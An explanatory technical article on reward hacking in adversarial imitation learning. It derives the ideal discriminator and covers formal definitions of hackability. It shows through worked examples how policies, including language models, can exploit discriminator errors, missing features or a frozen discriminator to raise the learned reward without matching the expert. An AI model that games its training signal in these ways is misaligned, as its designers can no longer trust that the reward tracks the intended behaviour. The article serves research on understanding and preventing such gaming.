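# Can a policy game the learned reward in adversarial imitation learning?

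## What is adversarial imitation learning, and what would count as gaming it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples, called demonstrations. The expert is the source of the demonstrations, such as a person driving a car or an older program that works well but slowly. The system that learns is the policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation or, for a language model, writes a response to each prompt. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the policy's task as approximating the expert's own policy from the demonstrations.

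The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as a list of situations with correct actions and fits the policy to them. Its errors are known to compound, because a small mistake carries the policy into a situation that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes a larger mistake.

In adversarial imitation learning, a second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The policy trains by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward) to make the two harder to distinguish. The reward comes from the discriminator's output, so nobody has to write it by hand.

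Ho and Ermon introduced the standard form of the method, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them apart from real ones. Most work in the following years was on simulated robots. More recently, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applied the method to a model that generates chords, and Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal applied it to the answers of language models in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026).

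### How GAIL works

GAIL represents behaviour as pairs of a state s and an action a. For a walking robot, the state might include the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action might be the forces applied at each joint.

1. The designers collect demonstrations from the expert. They do this once; GAIL never consults the expert again.
2. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the pairs it produces.
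3. The discriminator D trains on both sets of pairs, with the label 1 for the expert's and 0 for the policy's. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
4. A formula turns D(s, a) into a reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of that reward, while the discriminator stays fixed.
6. The program returns to step 2 with the new policy.

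The discriminator's training in step 3 minimises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for a classifier with two classes:

L(D) = −E_expert[log D(s, a)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

E_expert is the average over the expert's pairs, and E_policy is the average over the policy's. Confident mistakes add a large loss. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 adds 0.105 if the pair came from the expert and 2.303 if it came from the policy.

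In the original paper, Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that a pair came from the policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most modern implementations give the expert the label 1, as above.

Santana illustrates one round with invented scores. The discriminator gives the expert's behaviour 0.9 and the policy's 0.3. The policy changes and scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour and lowers the policy's score to 0.5. Ideally the process ends when the discriminator can no longer reliably tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

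In 2016 Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Each task had a true cost function, which they used to train the expert and score the results but withheld from the imitating policy. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target. These results show that a policy can learn real skills from a discriminator's output. But showing this required an independent measure of success, which designers usually lack when they turn to imitation because no good reward exists.

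### What the policy is supposed to match

The exact target of GAIL is the expert's occupancy measure: how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the form that Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give, it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, so ρ is a probability distribution. With γ = 0.9, a pair that occurs with certainty at step 0 and never again has an occupancy of 0.1. If it occurs only at step 10, its occupancy is about 0.035.

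The occupancy measure is a sensible target for two reasons. First, a policy's expected total reward is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by the occupancy measure. A policy that matched the expert's occupancy measure would therefore have the same expected total reward as the expert under every reward function defined on states and actions, including one that nobody has written down. Second, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy.

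In practice, the expert's occupancy measure is unknown, and the designers have only a finite sample of it. Ho and Ermon point out that matching a small sample exactly would prevent the policy from visiting any state-action pair missing from the data. The discriminator helps because it generalises from the sampled pairs to similar ones, but it can also generalise incorrectly.

### Three ways to turn D into a reward

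*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared the common reward formulas in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. GAIL and the 2025 work on music use −log(1 − D), while Wiliński and colleagues use log D for language models. AIRL, a later relative of GAIL, uses the sum of these two rewards, log D − log(1 − D). When the discriminator is accurate, this sum is the logarithm of the density ratio, which measures how much more often the expert produces a pair than the policy does.

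| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

All three rewards rise with D, so they rank any two pairs in the same order. But their signs differ, which can reward the policy for prolonging an episode or cutting it short.

The size of the differences between rewards also matters, because it determines how much a policy can gain from a discriminator error. When the policy produces a pair as often as the expert does, the correct output is 0.5, and GAIL's reward is 0.693. If the discriminator wrongly outputs 0.99 for behaviour that the expert never shows, GAIL's reward is 4.605, more than six times the reward for faithful imitation. Under log D the reward can never exceed 0, so a single error can gain the policy at most 0.693 over faithful imitation. Some later systems limit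 this gain by capping the reward. For example, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) caps the size of both positive and negative rewards.

None of this makes log D the best choice overall. In Orsini and colleagues' study, the AIRL reward did best when the demonstrations came from another trained agent, and −log(1 − D) did best when they came from humans.

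### When does fooling the discriminator count as gaming?

Textbooks describe the policy as trying to fool the discriminator, and with GAIL's reward this is literally true. For a state-action pair that the policy produced, −log(1 − D) is both the policy's reward and the discriminator's loss. A policy that earns a high reward by causing classification errors is therefore doing what the algorithm trains it to do, often by behaving more like the expert.

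A rising reward curve does not show whether the policy is gaming the reward either, because rewards from different rounds are on different scales. In Santana's example, the discriminator scores the policy's behaviour 0.7 before its update and 0.5 after it, so GAIL's reward for the same behaviour falls from 1.204 to 0.693.

Gaming a reward, or reward hacking, means raising it without getting closer to what the designers want. In adversarial imitation learning, this can happen in two different ways.

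The reward may rise without the policy's behaviour getting any closer to the expert's distribution. This usually happens because the discriminator assigns a high probability to behaviour that the expert would never produce.

Example:

A school marks essays with software trained on good essays. A pupil discovers that strings of long, rare words get top marks. The pupil's writing is no closer to a good essay than it was before, and any teacher who read it would notice at once.

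Alternatively, the policy may match the expert on all of the discriminator's inputs and still fail the true objective. The discriminator's output can be correct in this case, because nothing in those inputs distinguishes the policy from the expert.

Example:

A bakery judges an apprentice by comparing photographs of the apprentice's cakes with photographs of the master's. After some months nobody can tell the photographs apart, even though the apprentice has been using salt instead of sugar.

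Such a gap can easily arise, as it does in the language-model system of Wiliński and colleagues. Its discriminator receives eight numbers instead of the text of an answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and the length. Two answers with the same eight numbers earn the same reward, however else they differ. This design lets people inspect which features drive the reward, but Wiliński and colleagues state that it does not prevent over-optimisation.

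Leaving a property out of the discriminator's input matters when the true objective depends on that property and the policy can change it. Some omissions do little harm. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators given only states did almost as well on their control tasks as discriminators given both states and actions.

The two failures call for different remedies. If the discriminator overrates some behaviour, the policy will produce more of it, and the next round of training will include examples of it labelled 0, so retraining may correct the error. But retraining on the same kind of input can't help if that input leaves out the relevant information, as photographs of a dish leave out how much salt is in it.

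A borderline case arises when the demonstrations don't show what the designers want, because the expert was careless or had a different aim. A policy that copies such an expert perfectly also fails the true objective. The fault lies in the data, so it seems a stretch to call this gaming, but here too the designers can't detect the failure from the learned reward.

### The formal definition of reward hacking

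Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, typically the one that training uses (the proxy) and the one that expresses the true objective. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π expects under each. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

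J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The policy π′ scores strictly higher than π under the proxy reward but strictly lower under the true reward. Changing from π to π′ would therefore look like progress on the proxy while making the true outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. The owner's ranking is the reverse, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy instead rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it is still incomplete, but switching to a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy never leaves the owner worse off.

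Such harmless cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. Because total reward is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, two rankings can rarely differ without reversing the order of some pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

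In any one round of adversarial imitation, the discriminator is fixed and its output defines an ordinary reward function, so the theorem applies. Some policy therefore ranks above another under that round's reward but not under the true objective. The theorem does not cover the sequence of rounds, in which the reward that favored an exploit may be gone by the time the policy has learned it.

The definition also fits imitation that misses the point better than it fits reward without imitation. It needs a true reward for each state and action, and closeness to the expert's distribution can't be expressed that way, because whether another visit to a state brings the policy closer depends on how often it already goes there. The definition also requires the true reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in the proxy with a fall in true performance as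 the working sign of trouble, but adds that an exploit can also raise the proxy and leave the quality of the work unchanged. Gaming, as used here, includes that case.

Other researchers have objected that hackability is too weak a basis for predicting what will happen. Skalse and colleagues themselves stress that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise argues that knowing a bad pair of policies exists is not enough to tell whether the trained policy performs well or badly.

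Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, a reference for ordinary behaviour. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy achieved. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that never had anything to do with the goal, and the base policy's true reward provides a threshold for calling a result bad.

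In adversarial imitation, a natural candidate for the base policy is the policy from when the discriminator last trained. We can then test for gaming by scoring the policy with the same discriminator before and after its update, and measuring its true performance both times. If the score went up and performance went down, the update gamed the reward. This test requires a measure of true performance, and it misses exploits that waste effort without lowering performance.

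### How this differs from a fixed reward model

Many language models train on another kind of learned reward. Developers collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to predict them. They then hold the reward model fixed while the policy trains on its output, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Because the reward model learned from an earlier policy's answers, its predictions are most reliable for similar answers. Laidlaw and colleagues write that under strong optimisation, the correlation with the true reward breaks down and the language model eventually produces nonsensical responses.

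GAIL differs in two respects. First, its reward changes with the policy. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) calls the discriminator's output an adaptive reward signal. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the reward adapts because a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding cues that no longer separate the policy's answers from the demonstrations. A discriminator that stops learning has the same weakness as a fixed reward model.

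A preference model estimates how good an answer is, so a higher score is always better, whereas a discriminator estimates whether an answer came from the expert or the policy. Once the policy matches the expert on everything the discriminator examines, the discriminator's correct output is 0.5 for every answer, and the policy has nothing further to gain.

Wiliński and colleagues offer some evidence that this distinction matters. They took a small language model already trained on demonstrations and trained it further in one of two ways. Before this extra training, another language model preferred its answers to the original model's in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Maximising only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered that figure to 73.8%, while rewarding resemblance to the demonstrations, with the same scores among the features, raised it to 85.8%. The discriminator also received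 length and topics, so the gain may not come from rewarding resemblance alone. From a different starting point, the two methods did equally well.

The same study shows that telling sources apart and telling good answers from bad ones are different skills. For answers meant for children, the discriminator scored a random demonstration higher than a random model answer about 91% of the time. But when the discriminator picked the best of 16 answers from one model, the judge preferred that pick to a random alternative in only 62.7% of decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

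### Where gaming can come from

The learned reward can differ from the true objective for several reasons. The discriminator can make errors on behaviour outside its training data. If it keeps learning, it can forget what it learned from the policy's earlier behaviour. It can also lag behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained and the reward open to hacking. The sign of the reward can favour long or short episodes even when all the discriminator's probabilities are correct. The discriminator can also rely on spurious features, such as the lighting in a video, that separate the expert's data from the policy's but have no bearing on the task.

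## What does the theory guarantee, and under which assumptions?

GAIL's theory assumes an ideal discriminator, which outputs the correct probability for every state-action pair. Behaviour that the expert never produces gets no reward from it, and a policy that trains against it in small steps moves closer to the expert. This guarantee needs four assumptions, and no real system meets them all: the discriminator can represent any function, demonstrations are unlimited, the discriminator trains to completion before every policy update, and the alternating updates converge.

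### The ideal discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived the ideal output for networks that generate images, and the same derivation works for imitation. Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_π for the policy's. Minimising the discriminator's cross-entropy loss is the same as maximising

V(π, D) = Σ [ρ_E(s, a) log D(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))]

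where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. If D can be any function, its value at one pair places no limit on its value at another, so each term has its own maximum. The derivative of a term with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), which equals zero at

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

If a pair makes up 3% of the expert's behaviour and 1% of the policy's, D* is 0.75. Putting D* into GAIL's reward gives

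−log(1 − D*) = log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π)

so the ideal reward depends only on the density ratio. For the pair above it is log 4, or 1.386. The reward climbs as the ratio rises above 1 and flattens towards zero as the ratio falls. As Chirra and colleagues point out, GAIL therefore mainly encourages the policy to produce what it produces too rarely, whereas the AIRL reward also penalises what it produces too often.

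### What the policy minimises

Putting D* back into V shows what the policy is working towards. Let M be the average of the two occupancy measures, (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2. Then D* = ρ_E/(2M) and 1 − D* = ρ_π/(2M). Each of the two averages in V contributes −log 2, and what remains is

V(π, D*) = −log 4 + KL(ρ_E ‖ M) + KL(ρ_π ‖ M) = −log 4 + 2 JS(ρ_E, ρ_π)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mean of the two KL terms. It is zero only if the two occupancy measures are identical, and it reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.693, when they have no behaviour in common. (Ho and Ermon leave out the factor of one half, so their values are twice as large.)

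Example:

An expert driver takes route A on 80% of trips and route B on 20%, while the policy takes route A on 20% and route B on 80%. The optimal discriminator's output, D*, is 0.8 for route A and 0.2 for route B, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's route distributions is 0.193. GAIL's reward is 1.609 for route A and 0.223 for route B, so the policy shifts towards route A.

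The policy is trained to lower V, so in the ideal case GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this result on the condition that the cost function, which is the reward with its sign reversed, can take any form. The full objective also includes a bonus for acting randomly. With a positive bonus, the best policy is a compromise between imitation and randomness, but Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero on eight of their nine tasks.

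### Can a policy game an ideal discriminator?

Suppose the policy produces a pair that the expert never produces. Then ρ_E = 0 and the optimal discriminator's output is D* = 0/(0 + ρ_π) = 0, so GAIL's reward is −log 1 = 0, the lowest value it can take. Under the other two common formulas, the reward is minus infinity. The policy therefore gains nothing from producing such pairs when the discriminator is optimal.

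More generally, a sufficiently small policy update that raises the expected reward at D* also lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a fixed D, V depends on the policy only through the negative of its expected reward, so raising the reward lowers V. Because D* maximizes V, a slight change in D from D* has almost no effect on V. Goodfellow and colleagues use this argument in their proof of convergence.

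The guarantee does not extend to large updates. Suppose the expert takes route A on 60% of trips and the policy on 50%. D* is 0.545 for route A and 0.444 for route B, which gives rewards of 0.788 and 0.588. If the discriminator stays fixed, the policy maximizes its reward by always taking route A. This raises its average reward from 0.688 to 0.788, but also raises the divergence from 0.005 to 0.164. The policy has gamed the reward by moving away from the expert's distribution, even though the discriminator was optimal when it was last trained and the expert also takes route A. Training the discriminator again would lower the reward for route A to 0.470.

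### The reward at equilibrium

Once the policy matches the expert and D* is 0.5, every pair they produce receives a reward of log 2 (about 0.693), so the reward no longer ranks behaviours. A skilful movement that the expert makes constantly gets the same reward as a slip that the expert makes once in a thousand attempts. The final discriminator's scores are therefore no use for choosing between behaviours or training a second policy.

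Even before equilibrium, the reward is higher for behaviour that the policy underproduces, which may or may not be better. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It trains a small language model, the student, to imitate the answers of a larger one, the teacher. The discriminator's ideal score is the log density ratio plus a constant for each prompt. If the teacher gives answers of type A 80% of the time and the student only 20%, with type B making up the rest, the ideal score of A exceeds that of B by 2.77. The difference would be zero if the student matched the teacher. If half of the student answers used to train the discriminator instead come from older versions of the student, which gave A and B equally often, the difference falls from 2.77 to 2.01, although the answers themselves are the same.

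### Where neither the expert nor the policy goes

If neither the expert nor the policy produces a pair, both densities are zero and D* is 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number for such a pair. The loss is the same whether that number is 0.01 or 0.99, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates from its training pairs.

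In the ideal theory, this does no harm. A policy gets no reward for behaviour it doesn't produce, and as soon as it produces the behaviour, ρ_π is positive and D* becomes 0. In a real system, the discriminator corrects its output only some time after the policy's first visit, and until then the policy gets whatever reward the network happens to output.

Some theorems avoid the problem by assumption. Ma and colleagues assume a finite set of responses, each with positive probability under both teacher and student. Language models usually give every response some probability, so in theory 0/0 never arises. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear in the discriminator's training data, so its score is as arbitrary as if its probability were zero.

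### If the discriminator has limited capacity

The first assumption, unlimited capacity, means the discriminator can represent any function of the complete behaviour. A small example shows what can happen without this assumption.

Example:

A delivery has two yes-or-no features: whether it is on time and whether the parcel is intact. The discriminator receives only the first.

| Delivery | Expert | Policy |
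|---|---|---|
| On time, intact | 90% | 0% |
| Late, intact | 10% | 0% |
| On time, broken | 0% | 90% |
| Late, broken | 0% | 10% |

The discriminator's best output is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5 for on-time deliveries and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5 for late ones. Every delivery therefore earns a reward of 0.693, and the divergence that the discriminator can measure is zero. If the discriminator received both features, its best output would be 1 for intact parcels and 0 for broken ones, and the divergence would be at its maximum. If the customer wants parcels on time and intact, the expert succeeds on 90% of deliveries and the policy on none.

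More data or longer training would not help, as with the photographs of the apprentice's cakes. The learned reward neither favours nor penalises breaking parcels, so whether the policy breaks them depends on other pressures. If throwing parcels makes it easier to arrive on time, the policy will probably learn to throw them.

Even with the missing feature supplied, a discriminator may be unable to tell the policy from the expert. Suppose the expert stops at red lights and drives on at green, the policy does the reverse, and lights are red half the time. Suppose also that the discriminator can only add a score for the light's colour to a score for whether the car stopped. In both sets of data, half the lights are red and half the cars stop, so its best output is 0.5 everywhere. An ordinary neural network can combine these two features, but every network of finite size has some combinations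 of features it cannot represent.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can repeat only a fixed list of memorised samples and still produce a distribution that no discriminator with p parameters can separate from the full distribution by more than ε. The list needs about p/ε² entries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Giving the discriminator more real examples does not help, because its capacity is the limit.

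By analogy, a discriminator could fail to distinguish a policy with a limited range of behaviors from an expert with a far wider range. The analogy is loose, since an image generator can in principle output any image, while the environment restricts which states a policy can reach. The theorem also shows only that such a generator exists, and training may never find it.

Restricted discriminators were a practical concern for Ho and Ermon, whose 2016 experiments included two older imitation methods that built the reward by weighting a fixed list of features. These methods have no guarantee of imitating the expert if the expert's true cost function can't be built from that list. On a simulated four-legged robot, both produced policies that consistently performed worse than choosing actions at random.

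### If the discriminator can represent the true reward

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) showed in *Of Moments and Matching* that a discriminator can protect the true objective without unlimited capacity, as long as the true reward is among the functions it can represent.

Imitation can be described as moment matching, where a moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour. The discriminator searches its class of functions for the one whose average differs most between the expert and the policy. If the policy makes this largest difference small, the difference for every other function in the class is at least as small. So if the true reward is in the class, the policy loses little true reward relative to the expert, even though nobody knows which function that reward is.

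For episodes of T steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, Swamy and colleagues obtain

J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ 2Tε

J is the expected total reward, and ε measures how far the game is from equilibrium per time step. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the policy loses at most 20 out of a possible 2,000. The factor 2 comes from how the functions are scaled. The class must also contain the negative of each function. GAIL uses a logarithmic loss instead of a difference in averages, but Swamy and colleagues regard it as solving this game or a closely related one.

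This result separates harmless omissions from harmful ones. In the delivery example, the true reward depends on whether the parcel is intact. A discriminator that uses only punctuality can't represent that reward, so the bound doesn't apply. If the customer cared only about punctuality, the same discriminator would be adequate.

A policy with a small average loss can also fail badly in rare episodes. Swamy and colleagues describe an environment with a cliff, where a single wrong action at the start leaves the policy at the bottom for the rest of the episode. A policy that makes this mistake with probability ε loses about εT on average. With ε = 0.01, it performs perfectly in 99% of episodes and fails almost completely in the rest. The example also proves that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

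In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) bounded the same loss for GAIL with discounted rewards. Total reward is the average reward under the occupancy measure multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which they call the effective horizon. If the divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures is at most ε, the loss is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). For the Jensen-Shannon divergence and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 2√2. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 2.83, compared with a largest possible loss of 200.

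The corresponding bound for behavioural cloning contains 1/(1 − γ)², because cloning's errors compound. In this bound, ε is the KL divergence between the expert's and the policy's action distributions, averaged over the states the expert visits. The same values of γ and ε give a bound of 283, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Xu and colleagues stress that this does not make GAIL better overall, and cloning was competitive in experiments with many demonstrations.

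### If the demonstrations are limited

A finite set of demonstrations weakens the guarantee because the discriminator learns to separate two samples instead of two distributions. With continuous quantities such as joint angles, two samples will almost never share a pair. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that the real and generated datasets are disjoint with probability 1, however close the underlying distributions are. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can then output 1 for every recorded expert pair and 0 for every recorded policy pair, even if the policy matches the expert perfectly.

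Such a discriminator has minimised its loss on the data, but its reward is useless. Every recorded policy pair gets a reward of zero, so the reward doesn't show which behaviour to increase. The data do not constrain the discriminator's output away from the recorded pairs. In theory, the 0/0 problem affects only behaviour that neither the expert nor the policy produces, but here it affects almost all behaviour.

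Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence can be badly misleading when only samples are available. The divergence between a high-dimensional Gaussian and a finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum possible value. A generator that has learned the correct distribution can therefore seem as wrong as possible. Conversely, a generator that memorises the training examples matches the sample almost perfectly but is still far from the true distribution.

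Limiting the discriminator reduces this problem. For bounded versions of the training objective, Arora and colleagues prove that a sample gives an accurate estimate of how well p-parameter discriminators can separate two distributions. The number of samples their result requires grows roughly in proportion to p/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. A limited discriminator can't fit every accident of the sample, but it also fails to detect some differences between the distributions. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs (2017)* describes this as a balance and suggests that several methods in use already achieve a good one.

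Xu and colleagues put both sides of the trade-off into one bound for GAIL. If the true reward is a weighted sum of functions that the discriminator can represent, plus a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss in true reward ≤ ‖r‖_D / (1 − γ) × (policy error + sampling error + training error)

The terms have the following meanings:

- ‖r‖_D is the smallest total weight needed to build the true reward from the discriminator's functions. It falls as the discriminator becomes more flexible.
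- The policy error is how far the best available policy remains from the demonstrations.
- The sampling error comes from having only m expert pairs and m policy pairs. It rises with the discriminator's flexibility and falls with m.
- The training error is how far the final policy falls short of the best available one.

At one extreme, a discriminator that can output only constants has negligible sampling error. It scores all policies the same, so it cannot represent a true reward that distinguishes them, and the bound doesn't apply.

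The bound is very loose. One part of the sampling error is 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m), where Δ is the largest size of the discriminator's output. With Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000 pairs, this part is 0.73. With γ = 0.99 and ‖r‖_D = 1, this part alone allows a loss of 73. Reducing that loss to 1 would take about 5.3 million pairs. Yet in Xu and colleagues' experiments, GAIL trained on three expert trajectories per task, and its performance declined less than cloning's as the horizon grew. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting results.

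One of the theory's predictions received some support. Xu and colleagues restricted the discriminator with a gradient penalty, a loss term that discourages the output from changing sharply between similar inputs. On simulated locomotion tasks, a moderate penalty gave better policies than either a very strong penalty or none. According to the theory, using fewer layers in the network should also have helped, but they saw no significant effect. These experiments used only three random seeds.

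### Bounds from 2026

More recent theory asks what else a learner must be able to represent. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that can query the expert about states that they reach themselves. GAIL has no such access. Their algorithm, OVI, uses the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after taking an action in a state and then following the expert. If the learner can represent this function, OVI comes within ε of the expert's total reward, with high probability, after a number of queries of the order of

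H⁵ Q_max⁴ log(A) log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

up to further logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, Q_max the largest possible total reward, A the number of actions and |Q| the number of candidate value functions. Halving the tolerated loss ε multiplies the number of queries by 16. The learner doesn't have to be able to represent the expert's policy, which may be much more complicated than its value function. In simulated control tasks, OVI did better than the other methods tested, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

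One of the two negative results in the same paper is that, for tasks with more than one step, being able to represent the true reward is not enough in general for efficient learning, even with queries to the expert. This does not contradict Swamy and colleagues, who assume that some procedure has already brought the game close to equilibrium and bound the remaining loss. Viano and colleagues study what a learner needs to reach that point efficiently.

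The other negative result concerns learners that have only recorded demonstrations and can't act in the environment. Being able to represent the expert's value function is also not enough for them. The amount of data they need must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies, and some popular methods can fail even with infinite data. GAIL's policy acts in the environment but never queries the expert, so neither the guarantee for OVI nor this second limit applies to it directly.

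Viano and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that qualifies the older case against cloning. When the policy can represent the expert accurately, the apparent advantage of querying the expert over cloning disappears.

### If the discriminator is not fully trained

The third assumption, that the discriminator is fully trained before each policy update, is impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that such training would be computationally prohibitive and would lead to overfitting on finite data. They instead updated the discriminator once per generator update. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) adds that nobody can train a discriminator to convergence at every step in finite time.

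A discriminator that lags behind the policy still reflects density ratios for an earlier policy. In the driver example, the expert takes route A on 60% of trips. If the policy moves from 50% to 60% before the discriminator adjusts, route A still earns 0.788 and route B 0.588, so the reward favors taking route A even more often, although the policy already matches the expert.

Small policy steps limit this drift. Ho and Ermon's algorithm alternates one discriminator gradient step with one policy step of restricted size. They restricted the step size to cope with noisy gradient estimates, but this also keeps training closer to the conditions of the convergence proof. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise warned against training the generator too much between discriminator updates, because its outputs can collapse to a narrow range.

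### If the game does not converge

Even with a perfect discriminator at every step, the convergence proof covers only an idealised policy whose distribution can be adjusted directly. For a fixed discriminator, V is then linear in the occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon show that the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also possible, and descent in small steps doesn't get stuck. Real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, where none of this holds in general. Xu and colleagues mention a proof of global convergence for GAIL with neural networks, but it relies on elaborate assumptions about how the networks behave.

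The game may not have an equilibrium when the networks are limited in size. Arora and colleagues compare it to rock, paper, scissors, in which every fixed choice loses to some other choice. They prove that an approximate equilibrium exists if the generator is large enough, with a parameter count that grows roughly as the square of the discriminator's. At this equilibrium, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input.

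The proof makes no assumption about the target distribution. It gives the generator enough memorised outputs that no discriminator of the given size can distinguish them from that distribution. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, the policy may therefore have matched the expert, or it may still differ in ways the discriminator cannot detect.

Training also may not reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. The policy and the discriminator can keep adjusting to each other's changes and circle the equilibrium indefinitely, in which case the policy's quality depends partly on when training stops.

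## What does a policy do when the discriminator stops learning?

A policy that keeps training against a frozen discriminator can learn to exploit the discriminator's errors. The learned reward then keeps rising while the policy's behaviour moves away from the expert's. The risk depends largely on how far the policy can stray from the behaviour in the discriminator's training data.

### How the exploit develops

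A frozen discriminator extrapolates when its input is unlike the data in its last training set, so its output may be too low or too high. An underestimate may make the policy miss a good option, but training steers the policy towards overestimates. Reinforcement learning tries variations on the current behaviour and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent, so the longer the policy trains, the more likely it is to find an overestimate.

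Retraining could correct the overestimate, but a frozen discriminator never receives examples of the exploit, so the policy keeps moving towards it.

Example:

For example, a discriminator might score answers only by their length. The expert's answers average 330 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the policy's average 310, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.505 for a 330-token answer and 0.877 for a 1,300-token answer, although the expert practically never writes one that long. GAIL's reward is 0.703 for the first answer and 2.092 for the second. If the policy starts writing 1,300-token answers, further training should bring the discriminator's output for them close to 0. A frozen discriminator would keep giving them about three times the reward of a typical expert answer.

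This discriminator correctly learned from its training data that longer answers were slightly more typical of the expert. But its output compares the expert with an earlier version of the policy. The driver who ended up always taking route A had the same problem. A real network also makes extrapolation errors.

Robotics researchers met this problem early, and *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls it the classifier exploitation problem. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) compared two ways of training a classifier that rewards a robot for reaching its goal. The first classifier was trained once, on examples of success and on states from a policy that moved at random. The second, part of a method called VICE, kept training as the current policy's states were added as negative examples. Both worked in a simple maze, but on an object-pushing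 task the policy with the fixed classifier failed and VICE did much better.

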